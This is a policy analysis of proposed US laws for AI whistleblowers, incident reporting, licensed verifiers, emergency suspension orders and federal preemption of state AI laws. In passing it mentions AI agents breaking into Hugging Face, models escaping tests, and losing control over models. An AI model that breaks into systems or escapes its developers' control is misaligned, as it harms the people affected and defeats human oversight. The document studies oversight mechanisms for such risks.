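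Employers could also worry about weak claims from people they had good reason to fire. Under the aviation procedure the bill borrows, the Labor Department can make a worker pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees if her complaint is frivolous or in bad faith, but that is a trivial sum for an AI company. A stronger safeguard is that the worker must show some link between her report and her firing before the company has to prove anything. The proposed 90-day presumption would weaken that safeguard for recent reports.

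The most serious objection to the bill is that it does not keep sensitive reports secure. A report of an "AI security vulnerability" may explain how to steal a frontier model, and the bill would let a worker send it to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. It sets no rules for how their offices should store the report or whom they may show it to. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which should exclude leaks of classified information, but a company's security weaknesses are usually not classified. This is another reason for the bill to name an agency, which could receive these reports through a secure inbox and so protect both the company and the country.

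### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. The following month, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that the committee had taken no action a year later.

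Grassley then tried two ways to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors.

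Congress was still working on the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the Grassley-Coons amendment could still become law if the final version includes it. However, senators propose hundreds of amendments to the bill each year, and most never get a vote. The House's version has its own whistleblower protections, but these are part of a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents.

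In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, which is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's was probably one of them. Legal 500 still listed his bill as pending on 5 November.

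The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft follows good whistleblowing practice "to an extent" and consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

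The draft has since been split into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act on catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 of them cleared the House Science Committee in July but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said then that the bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a new version would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

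## Bills that would create a federal authority for frontier AI

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the job of an engineer who reports a danger, but it would not make anyone in the government responsible for handling the warning. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would come much closer by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports of AI incidents and letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that threatens a catastrophe.

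Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

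### What developers would have to do

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties and those of any tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
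| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

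A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that spends billions but has no revenue would stay in the lowest tier no matter how capable its models were.

The bill defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, but it usefully adds models that give someone non-public help with a cyber weapon. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

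The FRONTIER Act also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so three of its four kinds of incident require no harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase.

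The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the monitoring alert of 27 June had given OpenAI enough reason to believe it had lost control of a model, its report would have been due on 30 June. Each day counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If OpenAI had waited until 21 July, when it took public responsibility, it would have been 21 days late and could have owed up to $21 million. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

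The US attorney general could also ask a court to make a large developer comply with its own framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so the government could prevent some dangers without declaring an emergency.

The Under Secretary would be less independent than the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the former, while the president appoints the latter with Senate confirmation. The new Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with computing below the threshold, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

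### The engineer's report under the FRONTIER Act

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to open a confidential channel through which a developer or a "member of the public", presumably including an employee, could report a critical safety incident. The report would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and indicate whether it involved a model's use inside the company.

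An employee might have test logs in which a model breaks into a copy of a hospital's network. The model did what the testers asked and never left the test, so there has been no incident. She has found a catastrophic risk, but the bill's channel for reporting such risks accepts reports only from large developers. Her employer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal models, normally every three months, but it might leave this one out if it disagreed with her about the danger.

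If the model had escaped the test and reached the internet, she could report a loss of control. Even then, the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public. A practical reason is that a public form could attract thousands of complaints about chatbots. Congress could deal with that by requiring the Under Secretary to review reports from anyone who works or has worked for a frontier developer.

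The FRONTIER Act contains no protection against retaliation, so it would not stop an employer from firing an employee for making a report. The official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, lists no such protection either. The sponsors' June draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists whistleblower protections in its table of contents alongside transparency and verification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes them as protections for employees. The sponsors did not include them in the FRONTIER Act when they split up the draft.

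Still, the bill would help her indirectly by outlawing more of the conduct she might witness. If her company concealed a loss of control or ignored its framework, she could report that violation to the Under Secretary and rely on California's general whistleblower statute. The Under Secretary would also be an obvious "federal authority" under SB 53, so she would know she had written to the right office.

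The Under Secretary would have to restrict her letter to people who need to see it, but it might still be shared outside that office because state attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports. The bill exempts verifiers' reports from federal public-records requests but has no similar exemption for incident reports, so she would depend on the general exemptions for personal privacy and trade secrets.

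### Licensed verifiers

The Under Secretary could not subpoena the engineer's test logs or send inspectors to find them. At very large developers, private companies licensed by the Under Secretary, called independent verification organizations, would do most of the investigating. Each of these developers would hire one and give it timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff.

A verifier would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident, and could ask for the supporting material. So if someone at Commerce did take the engineer's letter seriously, a verifier could look at the logs. At a developer that had spent only $8 billion in three years, the Under Secretary could read the annual audit but could not order a new assessment.

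Verifiers apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths. At about $13 million per life, close to the figure federal agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the risk comes to $130 million. The model would pass if its expected benefits were $1 billion. The definition allows this calculation, though a good verifier would probably reject it as too crude.

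Verifiers would have mixed incentives. The developer chooses them, and the bill makes them immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their own willful misconduct. But verifiers would also have a strong reason to document problems, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified falls short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

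Verification would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence. Even if a suitable verifier were licensed on the day the rules came out, these developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects the market for verifiers to take years to set up.

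### Emergency orders

A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, on evidence from an engineer or anyone else.

An emergency order could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. No federal agency clearly has this power today. It would let the government stop a model that runs only inside a company, before it hurts anyone and even if the company has broken no law. Under the version introduced in the US House of Representatives, the process would go like this:

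1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
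3. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one expires. This requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and the main reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time.
5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

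If the company requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

Anyone bound by an order could owe up to $10 million a day for violating it, and could face up to ten years in prison if the violation is willful. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

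#### How imminent is imminent?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster. On a literal reading, a risk can be "present" today even if the disaster is years away. A company would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. The choice of reading would decide whether the Secretary could act on an engineer's warning about a model that might become dangerous after its next upgrade.

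Either reading still requires a possible disaster above the same thresholds as in SB 53. If OpenAI had reported its agents' behaviour in June, the Secretary would have needed evidence of a much larger danger than a break-in at one website to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this problem well, saying the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events".

#### Forty-five days without a judge

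Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The Secretary could apparently suspend a model for six weeks and let the order expire without ever defending the evidence before a judge. Commerce's export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the whole dispute could have taken place under one provisional order.

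The hearing is the company's main protection during those weeks, but it could expose the engineer. The Secretary would have to give the company "all information on which the Secretary relied", and the bill makes no exception for a source's identity. If the Secretary had relied on her letter, her employer could read it within weeks and then fire her without violating the bill.

A company that has lost the use of its main product should see the evidence against it. But Congress could let the Secretary remove a whistleblower's name from that evidence, or have a verifier confirm the whistleblower's claims so that the order was based on the verifier's findings.

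### What the exclusivity clause would take away

Emergency orders would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that purpose or effect, and a developer could sue to stop any such action taken without an emergency order.

For dangers of this kind, the clause would remove most of the improvised powers the government has used or might use:

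- Commerce could not use an export-control letter, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- The president could not use the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers.
- The FTC could not order a company to stop training a model by calling it an unfair business practice.
- CISA could not order a shutdown under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, unless Congress wrote an express reference to the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers into that bill.

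The White House could presumably still ask a company to hold back a model, as it did with GPT-5.6, because a request doesn't have to be enforced. But officials could not lawfully threaten to use one of those other powers if the company refused.

Much would depend on the official's stated reason for acting. Prosecutors could still charge a crime, and the SEC could still punish lies to investors. Commerce could defend another export-control letter as an ordinary measure to keep technology from foreign spies, and the developer would have to prove that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. Oddly, agencies would keep their old powers over a model's lesser dangers but lose them for the worst ones.

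The sponsors have good reason for the clause, because in June Anthropic had no clear procedure to follow and received no details of the government's concern. Under the bill, a developer would get a written basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and congressional committees would get a copy within three days. The bill would also provide the clear congressional authorization that courts look for under the major questions doctrine.

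The drawback is that federal action in an emergency would depend on one person, the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defended the June draft's use of both federal and state enforcers on the ground that the federal government should not be "a single point of failure". In emergencies, the Secretary would be a single point of failure at the federal level. An engineer could still persuade the FBI or the NSA that her company's model was about to cause a disaster, but the agency would then have to persuade the Secretary.

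### Other possible homes

Several other proposals would give part of this work to a different agency or give Commerce different powers. The table compares them on the four powers the engineer might need.

| Proposal | Receive a report | Protect the reporter | Investigate | Order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Commerce) | From developers and the public | No | Through verifiers, at very large developers | Yes, including emergency orders |
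| AI Incident Reporting Act (Commerce) | From developers | No | Yes, with subpoenas | Only about missing or false reports |
| American AI Security Act (NSA, under Commerce rules) | From developers, before release | None known | Yes, by testing models | Can generally hold up a release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (Energy Department) | From developers | No | Yes, by testing models | Bans release by companies that don't take part |
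| Secure AI Development Act (Senator Warner) | Through a voluntary system | None known | Through tests before release | None known |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (a board at CISA) | None known | None known | Yes | None known |
| Industry-backed regulator | Undecided | Undecided | Would vet models | Undecided |

#### Commerce

Commerce is the natural choice if experience with frontier developers matters most. Its testing centre, CAISI, already evaluates their models, and its export-control bureau has experience licensing and penalising companies. The June draft put CAISI in charge, according to Trahan's FAQ, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention it. Unless the new office is formally linked to CAISI, the engineer's letter could go to that office while the people best able to understand it work elsewhere in the department.

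A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also rely on the Department of Commerce. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require incident reports within seven days and let the department decide which models are covered. Moran's office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with these models.

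Moran's bill is better than the FRONTIER Act in one important respect, because it would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. They would have to report a model that could attack hospitals, even if it had never left the test environment. They would also have to report near-misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. If a company didn't report, an engineer there could report the violation of federal law, and Commerce could subpoena the logs. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day.

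In return, the government generally could not use a company's report to regulate or punish it, except for breaking the reporting rules. Officials could still use the report to prevent harm. The limits should make companies more candid. They would also make an insider's evidence more valuable, because they would not apply to information the government obtained independently. But Moran's bill does not give insiders their own reporting channel or protect them.

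Combining the list of reportable dangers in Moran's bill with the FRONTIER Act's public channel and emergency orders would serve the engineer better than either bill alone.

The main objection to Commerce is that it also promotes American business. In November, House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if the inquiry finds no such influence, an engineer might hesitate to send a report to a department that also works to increase her employer's sales.

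#### The NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

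Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, because a convincing test of whether a model can help with weapons may itself contain secrets. An insider could also tell the NSA where to look before it tests a model.

However, the reviews would focus on serious cyber threats and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A model that evaded its developer's control without showing dangerous abilities in those areas might pass, and one that the company never released might not need a review. Part of the NSA's job is also to break into foreign computers, so it has a reason to keep a newly discovered weakness secret even when fixing it would make the public safer.

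#### The Energy Department

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. Companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations could not release them without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control and misuse by enemies.

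The department's laboratories have supercomputers, scientists with clearances, and decades of experience guarding nuclear secrets and working with a technology that could kill a great many people at once. But the department, too, has a stake in AI, because it leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the programme, according to Lau and colleagues.

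#### An investigations board

The ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a board at CISA to investigate AI incidents. The case for the board is similar to that for the National Transportation Safety Board. Companies and their staff may speak more freely to investigators who cannot punish them, and the whole industry can learn from the findings. CISA also has far more money than CAISI. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in November.

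CISA has already had a board of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order. It investigated major hacks but had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. Congress could protect a new board better by writing its powers and its members' terms into the statute. The new board would still do most of its work after something had gone wrong, so it would be less useful to an engineer who wants to report a danger beforehand.

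Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would combine testing before release with a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Axios. Voluntary reporting works in aviation partly because pilots can report their own mistakes with little fear of punishment. It is less likely to work when a company wants to hide an incident.

#### An industry-backed regulator

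In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with help from the industry. Lau and colleagues note that the idea was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and fines them.

An AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees brokers, could pay industry salaries, which would help it hire people who understand frontier models. It could also update its tests faster than a government agency can change a regulation. But FINRA works because federal law requires most brokers to join and has the SEC supervise it. Without a similar statute, an AI regulator could only oversee companies that agreed to it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm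 before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body that uses government power probably needs government supervision.

The engineer would also be reporting her employer to an organisation it helped to fund. She might still get a fair hearing, but she would have good reason to worry.

### The case against any new authority

The strongest reason to be wary of a new authority is that politicians might abuse it, and the Trump administration's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 make that easy to imagine. A Secretary of Commerce with emergency powers could suspend a disfavoured company's main product for 45 days before a judge could examine the evidence.

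Honest mistakes could also be expensive. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would lose about $2.5 billion in 45 days, and its customers would lose the benefit of using it. At the same value per life as before, an order with a 2% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths would just about be worth that loss, but one with a 0.1% chance would not. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, so a cautious Secretary and one who wanted to punish a company could both find numbers to support an order.

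Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly address this concern because the heaviest duties apply to only a handful of companies.

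ARI, by contrast, objects that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. The Secretary could overrule that decision with an emergency order, but only if the danger is imminent and the Secretary finds out about it.

A new office could also fail for lack of money. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge fees to cover the cost of registering large developers, but it provides no other funding. An office that did little might be worse than none if people assumed it was reading their reports.

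These are good reasons to limit emergency orders, for example by letting a court review them within days. They are much weaker objections to an office that reads and checks insiders' reports and protects the people who send them, because a mistake by that office would do little harm. It is therefore strange that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary shut down a model but does not require anyone to read insiders' reports.

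### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act has support from people who often criticise AI bills. According to Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed it after opposing the June draft.

That support has not yet produced a vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and, in part, to the Science Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that Moran's bill went to Energy and Commerce in June.

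The Democrats' victory in November changed who will write the next version. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later, the text was still unpublished, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would require more incident reporting, require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and leave stricter state laws in place. They do not mention whistleblower protections.

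Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She could do so fairly easily in the House, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to take over the committee in January. But without Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, it would be harder to win the four Republican votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster.

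Democrats also have to decide who in Congress is responsible for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In the meantime, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. It could be useful for an engineer to contact its members, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

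There is some agreement that the federal government should handle catastrophic AI risks that cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, holds this view even though he opposes broad limits on state AI laws, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

President Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. He rejected mandatory licensing in his June order, which makes it harder to win his support for the Gottheimer-Lawler and Hawley-Blumenthal approaches than for incident reporting. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

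## How state and federal systems could work together

If Congress creates a federal office for AI security, it will also have to decide what happens to the state laws that address many of the same issues. That decision matters to engineers who want to report a danger, because most of their current protection comes from state law.

### Four ways to divide the work

Congress can displace state law with federal law (preemption). It can also set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or let state officials help enforce a federal law. A state can also treat compliance with a federal rule as compliance with its own.

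A federal law might give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the federal government, while a state law might give them 48 hours to report it to the state.

| Arrangement | What the company must do | Who can punish a failure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Report to Washington within 72 hours | Federal officials |
| Federal minimum | Report to the state within 48 hours and to Washington within 72 | The state for its own rule, federal officials for theirs |
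| Accepted compliance | Report to Washington within 72 hours, if the state considers that good enough | Federal officials, and the state if its law treats a missed federal deadline as a violation |
| Shared enforcement | Report to Washington within 72 hours, and obey any state rule that survives | Federal or state officials, both using the federal law |

Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* cites airlines as an example of preemption. When Congress deregulated airlines, it also barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services. State attorneys general still receive complaints about airlines but often can't act on them. In 2024 the US Transportation Department signed agreements that let a group of these attorneys general investigate complaints and refer them to the department. It promised to give their referrals priority.

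Federal law sets a minimum for workplace safety. About 20 states, including California, run their own programmes for private employers, and each programme must be at least as effective as the federal one. California began requiring employers to protect outdoor workers from heat in 2005, nearly two decades before the federal agency, OSHA, proposed a national rule. A worker who thinks her state is running its programme badly can complain to OSHA, which keeps her name confidential.

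California accepts federal compliance for part of its data breach law. A hospital that notifies patients of a breach in the way federal health law requires does not have to follow the state's separate rules on the notice's contents. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the hospital must still send the state attorney general a sample of the notice without patients' details.

Federal and state officials both enforce the federal health privacy law. Since 2009, state attorneys general have been able to sue under it on behalf of their residents. They must notify the US health department first if they can, and they cannot sue over a violation while the department has a case pending about it. The department asks people who file complaints whether it may reveal their identity during an investigation.

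### What SB 53 already allows

California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services forward developers' incident reports to the federal government. Under the same clause, they can also forward whistleblower reports from covered employees.

State officials do not have to forward reports, and they can do so without the whistleblower's permission. The California Legislature told them to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security before they send a report, but it did not mention the risk to the whistleblower. That may be an oversight, because the rules for the state attorney general's annual report do protect a covered employee's confidentiality.

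The letter could also lose some legal protection when it reaches a federal agency. SB 53 exempts it from California's public-records law, but federal agencies have to follow the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA protects confidential sources in law enforcement records, even when the information came through a state agency, so a letter at the FBI should be fairly safe from disclosure. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, does not enforce laws, so it would probably have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions for personal privacy and trade secrets.

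SB 53 also lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, once the state's Office of Emergency Services has designated that rule. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

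Congress has not passed a reporting law that California could designate. But guidance documents also qualify, so the office might be able to designate the voluntary practices that CAISI and two other agencies published in October 2026, if it judged them strict enough. If it did, a developer that chose to follow them would be legally bound to do so, because SB 53 treats failure to meet a designated federal standard as a violation of state law.

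This arrangement would work well for whistleblowers. If a company promised to report incidents to the federal government and then hid one, it would violate SB 53, and state law would protect employees who reported the violation. However, California might no longer receive the company's incident reports directly.

But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration has been trying to displace state AI laws since December 2025.

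### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and set conditions that could cost states with such laws some federal broadband money.

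An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the Justice Department's task force has to challenge state AI laws in court. Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, created the task force in January. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo listed possible arguments, including that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override them.

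The clearest result so far is in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's 2024 law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law would effectively make companies consider race, sex and religion. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law.

Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may be only part of the reason for the change, because companies had criticised the old law from the start and the state had already delayed it. As of late October, the two sides were still disputing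 what remained.

The administration has also tried persuasion, telling a leader of the Utah Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill, which would have let whistleblowers sue, had cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it then died in the Senate. The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce it.

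In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. A court would decide that question for itself.

#### Would these arguments work against SB 53?

The Colorado argument would not help much, because SB 53 concerns catastrophes, not discrimination. The argument about interstate commerce has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. There is also no federal rule on AI incident reports for SB 53 to contradict.

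A free speech claim might do better. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework is similar. But SB 53's ban on retaliation does not force a company to publish anything, so the whistleblower rules would probably survive even if a court struck down the publishing rules.

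Congress could decide whether states may keep their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two Democratic senators have since proposed a bill to repeal the December order (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws but let state attorneys general help enforce the federal law.

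### What states could do under the FRONTIER Act

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers and members of the public send to the Under Secretary. They could also opt in to receive licensed verifiers' assessments of the largest developers.

Suppose a developer reports a loss of control 30 days late, and California's attorney general has opted in:

1. He can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $30 million in total, and ask for a court order that makes the company comply.
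2. He must first send the US attorney general and the Under Secretary written notice and a copy of the complaint. If that isn't feasible, he can send them when he files the case.
3. The US attorney general can join the case and appeal the result.
4. If the US attorney general brings a separate case over the same violation, the court must pause California's.
5. California's case resumes if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding decision on the merits.

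If the US attorney general sues first, California cannot sue over that violation while the federal case is pending.

This closely resembles the medical privacy system, and it gives an engineer a second office that might act on her report. But a US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could sue it and settle for very little. The company would then argue that the settlement had permanently resolved the violation. Congress could prevent this by letting a state continue its own case unless a judge found the federal settlement adequate.

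The opt-in may also depend on the Under Secretary's cooperation. States would opt in under the Under Secretary's regulations, but the US House of Representatives bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write them and sets no deadline. Only states that have opted in can sue, so a company could argue that no state can enforce the Act until the Under Secretary issues the regulations.

The bill has no rule for two states that sue over the same violation. Unlike the medical privacy law, it also doesn't require a state to show that the violation affected its residents. A developer could face a dozen similar lawsuits, even though the bill is supposed to replace a patchwork of state laws.

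It also does not address what happens to a whistleblower's letter once a dozen state offices have it. The Under Secretary could write rules for sending the letter securely, but each state's public-records law would apply after it arrived.

### Which state laws would the bill displace?

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

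Because the section uses the word "new", California could argue that SB 53 is an old law and therefore survives. But a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the section targets. A judge who considered only the text might still side with California.

The sponsors' earlier draft, from June 2026, proposed a broader, three-year ban, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

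The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state frontier AI laws, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could. DLA Piper's reading seems better, because a law about how companies assess and manage the risks of the models they build is hard to separate from a law about developing those models.

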